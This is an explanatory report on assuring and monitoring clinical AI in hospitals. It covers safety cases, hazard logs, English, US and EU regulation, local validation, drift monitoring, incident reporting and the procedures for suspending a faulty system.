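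The written explanation is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, health care and high-rise building safety have since adopted them. The author of a safety case has to present test results and explain why they are good enough. AMLAS, the method behind the four rules for the AI Clinician, produces the part about the machine-learning model. The rest covers the people and equipment around the model.

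### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, a manufacturer might offer an AUC of 0.86 as evidence for the claim that a sepsis alert warns nurses in time to help. The argument would have to explain why a model that ranks patients well also warns early, and the studies of Epic's model suggest that the argument could fail at this step.

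A safety case also needs to state its context (the patients, wards, staff and software version it covers) and list its assumptions, which the author accepts without proof.

The following small safety case uses an invented hospital and invented figures. The main claim is that version 3 of a sepsis alert is acceptably safe for adults on six medical wards, where a rapid response nurse answers every alert. The hospital argues that it has looked for the ways the alert could harm patients and controlled each one, and that the wards will keep their existing early warning scores. Four smaller claims support this argument.

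| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The alert finds at least 75% of sepsis cases before anyone orders antibiotics | Six months of shadow deployment on the six wards | Next winter's patients will resemble those in the test |
| Nurses notice when a patient has no score | Simulated night shifts | Nurses will behave as they did in the simulation |
| A nurse can assess every flagged patient within 30 minutes | Alert counts from the shadow deployment, and staff rotas | Nobody moves the second night nurse to another ward |
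| Nurses still take observations on time | Times of observations before the alert went live | Nurses will not relax once they trust the alert |

The last column may be the most useful to clinicians. A ward manager who knows that the hospital moves the second night nurse every January can object to the third assumption. If the hospital had reported only that the alert was accurate, she would have had nothing to object to.

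### A hazard log entry

The hazard log supports the safety case by keeping a running record of hazards, their causes, their controls and the risk that remains. The entry below, also an illustration, covers a case where the software cannot calculate a patient's score.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient is developing sepsis but has no current score, and staff take the blank space to mean low risk |
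| Cause | The blood count is late, or the connection between the laboratory and the electronic record has failed |
| Effect | Late antibiotics, which could lead to organ failure or death |
| Existing controls | Nurses take observations and calculate an early warning score |
| Severity | 5 out of 5 (possible death) |
| Likelihood | 3 out of 5 (about four delays a year) |
| Risk with existing controls | 5 × 3 = 15, too high to go live |
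| Added control | The screen shows "No score: assess the patient" and the time of the last score; after one hour without a score, the software notifies the rapid response nurse |
| Remaining risk | 5 × 2 = 10 (about one delay a year), acceptable if the medical director agrees |
| Owner | Lead nurse for sepsis |

The likelihood comes from a chain of estimates. The six wards admit 600 patients a month, of whom 3%, or 18, develop sepsis. If 10% of those have no score when sepsis begins, about 22 patients a year are affected. If nurses' ordinary observations identify 80% of them in time, about four delays a year remain. If the added message and notification catch three quarters of those, about one remains. Shadow deployment can measure the 10%, but the shares caught by nurses and by the added message and notification are harder to check before the alert goes live.

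The entry overstates the risk by combining the frequency of a delay with the severity of a death, since most delays do not kill. It may also understate the risk, because the 80% describes nurses who had no sepsis alert. If nurses come to rely on the alert and observe patients less closely, this existing control will be weaker when the hospital needs it.

Safehand, a consultancy that trains safety staff, reports in *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that people interpret the headings "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in NHS England's template in many ways. In this example, a hospital that rated the initial risk before counting nurses' observations as an existing control would start from 22 delays a year, while one that counted them would start from four. The first hospital would appear to have achieved a much larger reduction in risk for the same hazard.

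### What English manufacturers and hospitals must produce

No single organisation has all the knowledge needed to write that entry. The manufacturer knows that its software leaves a blank when the blood count is missing, and the hospital knows how long its laboratory takes to return a result at three in the morning. England therefore has two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that put them into use.

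Under each standard, the organisation plans its clinical risk management, keeps a hazard log and writes a clinical safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence. A manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own, even if another hospital has already assessed the same product. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, covers risks to users and the environment as well as to patients. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the NHS still expects a separate hazard log and safety case report from manufacturers whose software is also a medical device.

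A clinical safety officer leads the work and signs it off. The officer must be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, with training in clinical risk management. She needs to know the software and the ward well enough to see how the system could fail and what the failure would do. She also has to be willing to tell a chief executive that a system isn't ready, which can be awkward because she works for the organisation that wants to sell or install it.

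Some systems receive an outside check. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* sets out a process in which suppliers submit their plan, hazard log and safety case report, and a national safety group reviews them before authorising release. The review covers the manufacturer's half of the argument, but it cannot establish whether a particular hospital has enough nurses to answer the alerts.

### How many systems have a safety case?

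The standards date from 2009, but until recently nobody knew how widely organisations followed them. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. 204 organisations replied, and 178 reported a combined 14,747 deployments of digital technology, counting a product once for each organisation that uses it.

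| Documented assurance | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both standards | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's standard only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's standard only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question. In the median organisation, 25.6% of deployments met both standards. The overall figure is lower because organisations with many systems tended to do worse. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance. The largest of them had 50 systems, so full compliance is possible at that scale.

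These figures cover all digital tools, not just AI, and some of the tools may pose little danger to patients. The total of more than 10,000 unassured deployments is partly extrapolated. Organisations that answered every question reported 5,982, and Oskrochi and colleagues applied the same rate to the rest. Hospitals evidently disagreed about what to count, since one trust reported 1,115 systems and others reported three. Some of the researchers sell clinical safety services, so they have a commercial interest in the result, though the organisations supplied the numbers.

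A system without a safety case may still be safe. Many of these systems are old, and a council of clinical safety officers has argued that the risk is probably lower when software has run for years without trouble. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for a long time. Their best example is a heart disease risk calculator that used wrongly mapped diagnosis codes in one record system from 2009 to 2016, affecting at least 260,000 people. A patient who has a heart attack after receiving too low a score looks like any other patient with a heart attack, so years without a reported problem were weak evidence of safety.

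Lack of staff explains part of the poor compliance. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* describes an August 2026 follow-up analysis that found NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers. Trusts in the original study had an average of 107 systems. At about 1,650 working hours a year per officer, that leaves about 20 hours a year for each system, including new assessments, updates and incidents. This is an overestimate, because many officers fit the work around another job. Oskrochi and colleagues add that officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

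Some organisations also misunderstood what they had to do. One told the researchers that it reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when it developed them further. A few refused to answer, citing legal exemptions for preventing crime or protecting health and safety.

The law has also been fairly lenient. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the current duty as to "have regard to" the standards, although Oskrochi and colleagues call them legal requirements. Parliament has since created a power to require full compliance, which was extended to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use this power.

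### Fitting the standards to AI

NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024. Its focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers wanted to keep the standards mandatory but identified AI as a serious gap. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The 2018 versions remain in force during the review.

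NHS England's consultation asked whether lower-risk products should have fewer requirements, and whether experienced people who are not registered clinicians should be able to become safety officers. The second change could ease the shortage, but an officer who has never worked on a ward might accept a two-minute alarm delay that a nurse would question. The only question about AI was whether the implementation guidance should cover it. According to the questionnaire, changes to the requirements themselves will probably come from a different set of questions, none of which mentions AI. Respondents could propose missing requirements there, but unless they propose some for AI, the consultation may lead to better guidance on AI without any new requirements.

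Lee and colleagues explain why the usual safety case is harder to make for AI. Engineers design an ordinary control system to a specification and can argue that the system meets it, whereas developers of a large language model discover much of what it can do after training. They often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than existing practice. The supplier may also update the model without telling the organisation using it. A hospital whose AI scribe relies on another company's language model could therefore have a careful safety case for a version that has since been replaced. One remedy is to specify the model version in the safety case's context and require the supplier by contract to give notice of every change.

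Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations of the model's behaviour to the existing documents. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* works through a simulated sepsis alert. An analysis of which inputs drove the alert's predictions showed that it relied heavily on age and white blood cell count, and very little on breathing rate and lactate. The safety team recorded a new hazard, that the alert might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers then retrained the model, checked that it relied on its inputs more evenly, and added the new analysis to the safety case. After the alert goes live, regular checks would look for changes in how much it relies on each input.

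The first step is promising because a clinician can question a list of influential inputs without understanding the software. Such a list could have prompted someone to ask about antibiotic orders in the original Epic model. The later steps are weaker evidence, because a better balance of inputs does not show that the alert finds more patients with sepsis. More weight on lactate could even cause label leakage, since clinicians often order that test when they already suspect sepsis. The retrained model might then give doctors less warning, even if it looks more sensible to them.

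Gigiu accepts that explanations can be incomplete or misrepresent the model, and treats them as support for other tests. Nobody has tried the proposal on a live system. For the hazard log, explanations seem most useful for identifying suspected problems, which the hospital then has to test on patients' records.

### American hospitals have to judge more for themselves

The United States does not generally require hospitals to write a safety case. Device regulation applies mainly to manufacturers and does not cover all decision-support software. Under a 2016 law, software is not a medical device if it gives recommendations to clinicians, does not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

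The FDA issued new guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Among other changes, it said it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its 2022 guidance had treated a single recommendation as a reason to regulate.

The exclusion depends on what the clinician is able to review, regardless of whether she will have time to review it. A treatment recommender could show its sources and reasoning clearly enough to qualify, yet the doctor with 48 recommendations to check in one night would still accept most of them without reading them. Only the hospital, which sets her workload, can then decide whether the arrangement is safe.

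Many hospitals do some of this work. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test. A federal analysis of the 2024 survey reported higher rates of both kinds of testing. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and a "yes" could mean anything from a thorough study to a comparison of a few hundred records.

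In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on using AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends seven things:

- a governance structure and policies for AI
- privacy, and openness with patients
- data security
- continuing checks on quality
- confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
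- staff training

The guidance is voluntary and deals mainly with the organisation, while a safety case deals with one system in one place. A hospital could set up the committee, write the policies and train its staff without having to explain why its sepsis alert is safe on the night shift.

FDA authorisation does not fill that gap. John Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among the agency's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023, fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes and nearly half did not state the study design. A summary may leave out some of the manufacturer's research, and a device that only measures the size of a heart chamber hardly needs an outcome trial. But a hospital that buys an authorised triage tool will usually find evidence that it classifies scans correctly, and will have to look elsewhere for evidence that using it improves patients' health.

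### Duties in the European Union and a commission in Britain

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the manufacturer, and the deployer. Most AI that needs an independent assessment under EU medical device law counts as high-risk. Its provider has to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, show that the system is accurate and robust, and monitor the product after sale.

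A hospital that deploys such a system has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider. It must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. This duty could cover a laboratory connection for the sepsis alert that fails at night, or a pressure sensor for the hypothetical infusion pump that nobody has moved with the bed.

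These duties were due to begin in 2026 and 2027, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, EU medical device law still requires manufacturers to manage risk and evaluate their products clinically, but hospitals do not have the AI Act's specific duties for high-risk systems.

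Britain is outside the Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission took evidence from the public and industry until February 2026 and was due to recommend a new regulatory framework in 2026. Its recommendations are advisory, so nothing would change for manufacturers until the regulator or Parliament acted on them. For now, English hospitals work with device law and the two clinical safety standards.

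### What local tests can and cannot show

Under any of these systems, a hospital's best evidence before going live usually comes from its own patients. The simplest form of local validation is to run the AI on the hospital's past records and compare its output with what happened. This is quick and cheap, and it can show that the hospital needs its own alert threshold, as Michigan and Emory did for Epic's sepsis model.

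Testing a model on old records can make its alerts look more useful than they would be in live use, because the records may not show when each result became available. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 2.00 and the laboratory reports the result at 3.30. If the database files the result under 2.00, the model can use it in the test 90 minutes before anyone on the ward could have seen it, and any alert based on it during that time could not have happened in practice.

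Shadow deployment avoids this problem because the software has to work with whatever data has arrived. It also shows how often the connection fails, how many patients have no score, and how many alerts a nurse would have received on the busiest night of the month. The hospital could use those counts to plan staffing.

Both methods need enough patients. The invented hospital has 18 cases of sepsis a month, so it needs between five and six months to collect 100. If the alert finds 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough for many decisions. But if only 15 of the 100 patients have kidney failure and the alert finds 12 of those, the interval runs from 55% to 93%, which is too wide to tell whether the alert works well or badly for them. The hospital could wait for more cases, but the manufacturer might release a new version in the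 meantime. Hospitals could instead pool their results for small groups, provided they use the same version and define sepsis in the same way.

Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem. In Nairobi, one patient died after the AI tool had generated red warnings that the clinician could not see. A hospital running a shadow deployment could ask an independent clinician to review the highest scores and intervene if a patient seems to be in danger. This would protect some patients, but the hospital would no longer know what would have happened to them without the alert.

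Neither method can show what staff will do with the output, because nobody acts on it. A shadow deployment may record 12 alerts on a ward in one night, but it cannot show whether the nurse will still answer the twelfth as quickly as the first, whether staff will gradually become less vigilant, or whether patients will get antibiotics sooner. Simulation can supply a little of this evidence, as in the second claim of the illustrative safety case. To get the rest, the hospital has to introduce the alert on one or two wards and compare them with wards that do not have it yet, preferably choosing at random which wards get it first.

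### Paper safety

Critics of safety cases can point to the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. He also found that they had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The argument that old hospital software is probably low-risk rests on a similar assumption.

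Engineers call this "paper safety". Oskrochi and colleagues mention safety cases for hospital software that are barely altered templates, that nobody updated when the system changed, or that one organisation copied from another. They counted such documents as compliant in their survey, so the share of systems with a useful safety case is probably below 17.3%.

A more basic criticism is that someone asked to argue that the alert is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made this objection to safety cases in general. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a related objection about the most advanced AI models. He argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

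Feakins and colleagues reply that these criticisms describe badly done safety cases. They think the argument should come from risk management that starts with the design and continues until the system is taken out of use. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the engines passed their final tests. By that standard, a hospital that writes its safety case in the week before launch is too late, because the case can no longer influence which product it buys or how many nurses it needs.

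That reply shows how a safety case could be useful, but not that most are. The English survey doesn't show this either, because it did not compare harm to patients from systems with and without a safety case. The stronger defence may be that having no safety case is worse. The hospital still assumes that the second night nurse will be there, but nobody has written the assumption down, so the ward manager has no chance to correct it.

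The bias towards a favourable conclusion needs a separate remedy. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change their writers' attitude. The Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues. A hospital could instead assign a clinician from another department to argue that the alert is unsafe, with access to the same data and enough time.

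The hospital could also decide beforehand which results would stop the launch. For the sepsis alert, the safety officer might write, before the shadow deployment begins, that the alert will not go live if more than 15% of patients with sepsis have no score when the sepsis starts. If the result is 22%, she does not have to persuade anyone that 22% is too high. The chief executive would need to agree to the limit at the outset, because the hospital may already have paid for the software by the time the result arrives.

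## How do hospitals find out that a system in use has become unsafe?

A limit on missing scores, agreed before launch, can keep a bad sepsis alert off the wards, but it doesn't help if the laboratory replaces its software a year later and twice as many patients have no score. Baydili and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it, because patients, clinical practice, equipment, diagnosis codes and the data from other systems all change. To notice this drift, a hospital needs to measure the system's performance itself as well as collect error reports from staff, because many AI errors go unreported.

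### Errors that nobody reports

Hospitals often learn about unsafe care from the clinicians, patients and relatives who notice it. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), explains that this works poorly for AI because patients usually cannot see that software played a part in their care. Staff may not know either, for instance if a vendor has added AI to a product they already use.

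The hardest error to report is an alert that did not fire. Suppose the sepsis alert does not fire while a man becomes seriously ill overnight. The nurse sees a patient who got worse quickly, which happens on any ward, and has no reason to suspect the software. If anyone files a report, they will probably write that staff recognised sepsis late.

A wrong output can look like a clinician's mistake. If a doctor accepts a tenfold overdose from a treatment recommender, the prescription is recorded under her name. The hospital may send her for retraining while the software recommends the same dose to other doctors.

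Even a report that mentions the software may be of little use to an investigator. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, note that ordinary reporting forms have no place to record the model's input and output, what the user saw on screen or which version was running. By the time somebody investigates, the supplier may have updated the model, so the same input may give a different answer.

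Hospitals also lack a common definition of an AI incident. According to *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found no agreed definitions of AI incidents or criteria for reporting them in any industry. A hospital that records 30 AI incidents a year may therefore be more dangerous than one that records three, or it may just be better at recognising them.

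### What a hospital can measure

Measurement does not depend on anyone noticing an error. The table applies the main measures to the illustrative sepsis alert.

| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no blood count after an hour | Results that arrive on time but are wrong |
| Calibration | Whether 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop sepsis | Errors that cancel out between groups |
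| Alert and override rates | Alerts per 100 patients, and the share that nurses dismiss | Whether the nurses were right |
| Subgroup results | Share of sepsis cases found among patients with kidney failure | Changes in groups too small to measure |
| Outcomes | Time to antibiotics, and deaths from sepsis | Whether the alert caused the change |

Checks on the system's input data give the earliest warning. A hospital can see within hours that blood counts have stopped arriving, but it may need months to see an effect on deaths.

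Calibration can get worse while the AUC, which measures only ranking, stays the same. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients, but 20 of them develop it instead of 10. If the true risk has doubled for everyone, the model still ranks the patients at highest risk first. But a hospital that sends a nurse when the predicted risk reaches 10% now sends one only when the true risk reaches 20%. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Chi and others in which calibration worsened in this way while ranking remained fairly good.

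An average can also hide a local failure, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns. Suppose an AI system reads 95% of scans correctly, and the hospital then buys a new scanner that produces a tenth of its images. If accuracy on those images is only 75%, overall accuracy falls to 93%, a drop that might not worry anyone. To find the problem, someone, probably a radiographer, has to think of separating the results by scanner.

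Override rates are harder to interpret. If nurses dismiss more alerts than they did last year, the alerts may have become less accurate, or the nurses may be busier. If they dismiss fewer, they may have learned to use the system well, or they may have stopped checking whether its alerts are right. A hospital can find out which explanation is correct by having a clinician review a sample of dismissed and accepted alerts.

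To find cases the software missed, staff have to check patients it classified as healthy. In a skin lesion service that El Arab and colleagues include in their review, consultants gave some cases a second reading, and staff tracked patients who came back. If a patient returns with a melanoma six months after the software classified the mole as benign, the software may have made an error that no one reported at the time.

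### Why a good alert can look like a failing one

An alert's measured accuracy can fall once staff start acting on it, because they prevent some of the deterioration it predicted. In the hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 20 will deteriorate within a day unless somebody intervenes. The alert flags 16 of those 20, along with 98 stable patients. If staff respond and prevent eight of the 16 from deteriorating, those eight count as false alarms in the records. Positive predictive value then appears to halve, from 14% (16 of 114 alerts) to 7% (8 of 114).

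The table compares this with three other situations. In the last one, the alert has become worse and flags only eight of the 20, but it still flags 114 patients in total.

| Situation | Deteriorated after an alert | Deteriorated without an alert | Measured positive predictive value | Measured sensitivity | Total who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alert, nobody responds | 16 | 4 | 14% | 80% | 20 |
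| Good alert, staff prevent half | 8 | 4 | 7% | 67% | 12 |
| Good alert, staff prevent all | 0 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Worse alert, nobody responds | 8 | 12 | 7% | 40% | 20 |

If staff prevented every deterioration the alert predicted, the only patients to deteriorate would be those it missed, and the software would appear useless. If nurses who had been preventing half the deteriorations grow tired of the alert and stop responding, its measured positive predictive value rises from 7% back to 14%. A manager watching only that figure would see an improvement, although eight more patients had deteriorated. Self-fulfilling predictions also distort the record, by making wrong predictions look right.

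If the model were retrained on these records, it would learn that patients with the warning signs often stay well, much as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective, and it might stop flagging them. A 2025 study by Kim and others, cited by El Arab and colleagues, found that this kind of feedback can make a successful model appear to deteriorate, and that monitoring designed to allow for it can prevent harmful retraining.

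As a simple precaution, hospitals can track the total number of patients who deteriorate as well as the alert's accuracy. In the table, the good alert and the worse one both have a positive predictive value of 7%, but 12 patients deteriorate with the good alert and 20 with the worse one. The total can also change for other reasons, such as a mild winter or an extra night nurse. Clinicians could therefore review a sample of alerts and judge whether each patient was in danger when the alert fired, though they will sometimes disagree.

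The cleanest method is to withhold a few alerts at random and see what happens to those patients. A hospital might reasonably do this with a reminder about a routine blood test. Most clinicians would probably refuse to do it with sepsis alerts, because hiding them raises the same ethical problem as a shadow deployment.

### More advice than evidence

Most publications on monitoring recommend it, but few show how well it works. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of what happens to clinical AI after development. The reviews consistently advised hospitals to monitor systems in use, but they offered no standard for how to monitor, when to act or what to do, and little evidence from routine care.

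A review of 18 individual studies by the same lead author found much the same gap, but it is not independent confirmation because it covers a similar topic and its searches ended on the same date. An earlier review by a different team, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources. About a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline. The frameworks Evans and colleagues examined also give clinicians no role in monitoring.

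The few studies of live systems suggest that monitoring is most useful when somebody has the power to act on it. In one study that El Arab and colleagues describe, staff tracked the software's errors and how often images failed to reach it, and used what they found to change the routing rules and replace a model. None of these studies shows that patients did better because of monitoring. A trial could compare hospitals with and without a monitoring programme, but serious failures may be too rare for a small trial to detect a difference.

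### Device reports and recalls in the United States

The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 such reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%), but another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. An earlier analysis by David Lyell and colleagues covered 266 reports from 2015 to 2021. Only 7% described problems with how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. This is a reason for hospitals not to monitor only the software, although people may report a mistake in use only if it hurts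 someone, which would inflate the ratio.

Recalls give a second count. Branden Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices (6%) had been recalled, a total of 182 times, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. A recall can mean a software update or a corrected label as well as the removal of a product, so not every recall indicates a dangerous algorithm. Users also have more chances to find a fault in a device that is widely used.

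Neither count can be converted into a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many patients these devices have affected. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Researchers found evaluations of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission for only three of them, so problem reports and recalls are among the few public signs of how the rest affect patients. Many AI systems used in hospitals are missing from the database. Joyce and colleagues note that AI for writing notes often falls outside the FDA's authority, so an AI scribe that leaves out a penicillin allergy might never appear in it.

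### A morbidity and mortality review for software

Hospitals already learn from individual cases at morbidity and mortality conferences, where surgeons present a death or complication to their colleagues, work out what contributed to it and agree what to change. Mui and colleagues propose a similar five-step review for AI errors and near misses. One of their examples concerns methotrexate, which people with rheumatoid arthritis usually take once a week and which can be fatal if taken every day by mistake.

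In the example, a patient needs a refill, but only part of her medication history has reached the clinic. She says she takes the drug daily, and a pill bottle from elsewhere seems to confirm this. The AI tool relies on this information and makes an unsafe recommendation. The review might then proceed as follows.

1. **Detection.** A pharmacist notices the daily dose and reports it.
2. **Intake.** The clinician records which tool she used, what information it had, what it recommended, what a safe answer would have been and what she did next.
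3. **Preservation.** Staff save the input, the output, the model version and any logs before an update can change them.
4. **Review.** Clinicians, a pharmacist and informatics and safety staff work out where the error began and how it could have reached the patient.
5. **Correction.** A named person becomes responsible for each change, with a deadline and a follow-up.

The group also classifies the case in four parts. The trigger was the incomplete history and the misleading bottle. The mechanism was that the software relied on an outside source and did not detect a well-known danger. The clinical pathway was an unsafe recommendation that could have caused severe harm if the clinician had accepted it. The corrective actions include a fixed rule that checks how often any patient is due to take methotrexate, and pharmacist review of high-risk refills.

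Classifying cases this way helps the hospital check whether it has corrected the right problem. Telling clinicians to be more careful would leave the software just as likely to accept the next wrong bottle. The fixed rule works even if the clinician is tired and the model has changed, and pharmacists already know which other drugs need such a rule.

Mui and colleagues would let the group review a case even when the technical record is incomplete. If nobody knows which model version was running, for example, the group would treat the missing information as a weakness that the hospital should correct. The group would also review cases in which a clinician used a consumer chatbot that the hospital had not approved.

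So far, the evidence consists of five written cases about medicines. Two reviewers applied the four-part classification to each case and agreed on all 20 judgements. Their initials match those of two of the framework's designers, so the agreement is weak evidence of how other people would use it. No hospital trial has shown that the reviews prevent errors. The reviews also depend on somebody noticing a case, so a hospital could add a few patients each month whose sepsis the software missed, whether or not anyone had complained.

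### Adding AI to existing reports

A simpler change is to ask about AI on the form staff already use to report safety events. Duke Health, Duke University's hospital group, has added an AI flag to its safety reporting system. When a report is flagged, a clinical reviewer who knows about AI joins the usual investigation, along with the clinician and the technical expert responsible for the AI system involved. Complaints that are not safety events, such as a screen that interrupts nurses at the wrong time, go into a separate record. Dashboards show leaders how often problems occur and how serious they are.

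The flag adds little work, but it depends on someone suspecting the software. If the nurse in the sepsis example does not think of the silent alert, she will not tick the box. A hospital could partly solve this by automatically recording which AI tools had processed the patient's data, so that the investigator can consider them even if the nurse did not.

AHRQ's federal issue brief on diagnostic safety similarly advises hospitals to define an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their reporting systems and train risk managers to recognise how AI might have contributed to harm. It also advises them to compare a system's performance in use with the vendor's figures, which would not depend on reports.

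Pooling reports from several hospitals could reveal a fault that looks like a chance error in any one of them. ECRI opened its reporting network to AI-related errors and risks in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). If ten hospitals each report one wrong dose from the same AI recommender, ECRI might see a pattern, provided the reports name the product and its version.

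| Measure | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| AI flag in safety reports | In use at Duke Health; effect on harm not established |
| ECRI's network for AI errors | Open since August 2026; too new to judge |
| Morbidity and mortality review of AI | Two reviewers applied it to five written cases |
| AI categories and a definition of an AI event | Recommended by AHRQ |

### Who can switch the system off?

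A warning helps patients only if someone can act on it. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide before launch which results would trigger action, who makes the final safety decision, how to pause or disable the system, and how staff will work without it. They also recommend that, where possible, the group overseeing a system be separate from the team that introduced it. A doctor who spent two years introducing a sepsis alert, for example, may be slow to accept that it has stopped working.

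*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, also calls for preset triggers for retraining, restricting or withdrawing a tool. Neither publication gives a threshold that would suit every system, and a calculation shows why. The illustrative hospital has 18 sepsis cases a month, and its alert normally misses 20% of them, or 3.6 on average. Suppose a fault doubles the miss rate to 40%. The table shows how three possible triggers would perform, assuming exactly 18 cases every month.

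| Trigger | False alarms if the alert is unchanged | Average time to notice the fault | Extra cases missed in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more misses in a month | Once in 20 months | 1.6 months | 6 |
| 8 or more misses in a month | Once in 5 years | 2.3 months | 8 |
| 7 or more misses two months in a row | Once in 33 years | 4.2 months | 15 |

With a stricter trigger, the hospital investigates chance variation less often, but more patients go without a warning before anyone acts. Choosing between the two triggers takes the same kind of judgement as choosing the biopsy threshold for a mole. If the trigger only starts an investigation, the looser one seems sensible, because an unnecessary review every 20 months is a small burden. It would be harder to justify turning off the alert on the same evidence.

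Hospitals should act on some faults without waiting for monthly figures. If the software attaches scores to the wrong patients, the senior nurse on duty should be able to suspend it immediately, even at night, without finding the medical director. The hospital could require the safety officer to approve turning it back on. Staff would sometimes suspend the system needlessly, but they could respond faster to real faults.

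A hospital can limit what a system does instead of switching it off, and this is sometimes safer. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions that made them acceptable no longer hold. For example, a system that renews prescriptions by itself could go back to drafting them for a doctor's approval if its connection to the pharmacy record became unreliable. The proposal is untested, and in this example it would work only if a doctor were available to approve the drafts.

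If an update caused the problem, the hospital may prefer to go back to the previous version. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says hospitals should keep that option open. If the software runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital can go back only if the contract allows it.

How staff work without the system depends on what it did for them. The six wards kept their early warning scores, so nurses can fall back on those. The screen has to show clearly that the alert is off, since staff may take a blank space to mean low risk, a hazard already listed in the hazard log. A radiology department that lets software sign off 8.5% of its chest X-rays needs radiologists free to read them when the software stops. Staff may also be out of practice or less attentive after working with the software, so hospitals should rehearse working without it, as many already do for a failure of the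 electronic record.

Earlier patients may still need help after a hospital turns off a faulty system. If an AI system that reads scans has been missing cancers for three months, staff have to find the scans it marked as normal and read them again. Agyei's proposed framework includes communication with patients. To know which patients to contact, the hospital needs a record of which version of the system processed each scan.

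### Can hospitals afford this?

Monitoring takes staff time. Reviewing all 18 sepsis cases and 30 randomly chosen alerts each month, at 10 minutes each, would take a clinician eight hours, which is manageable for one system. The English trusts in Oskrochi and colleagues' survey had an average of 107 systems each. Reviewing all of them this closely would take 856 hours a month, or the work of about six full-time clinicians.

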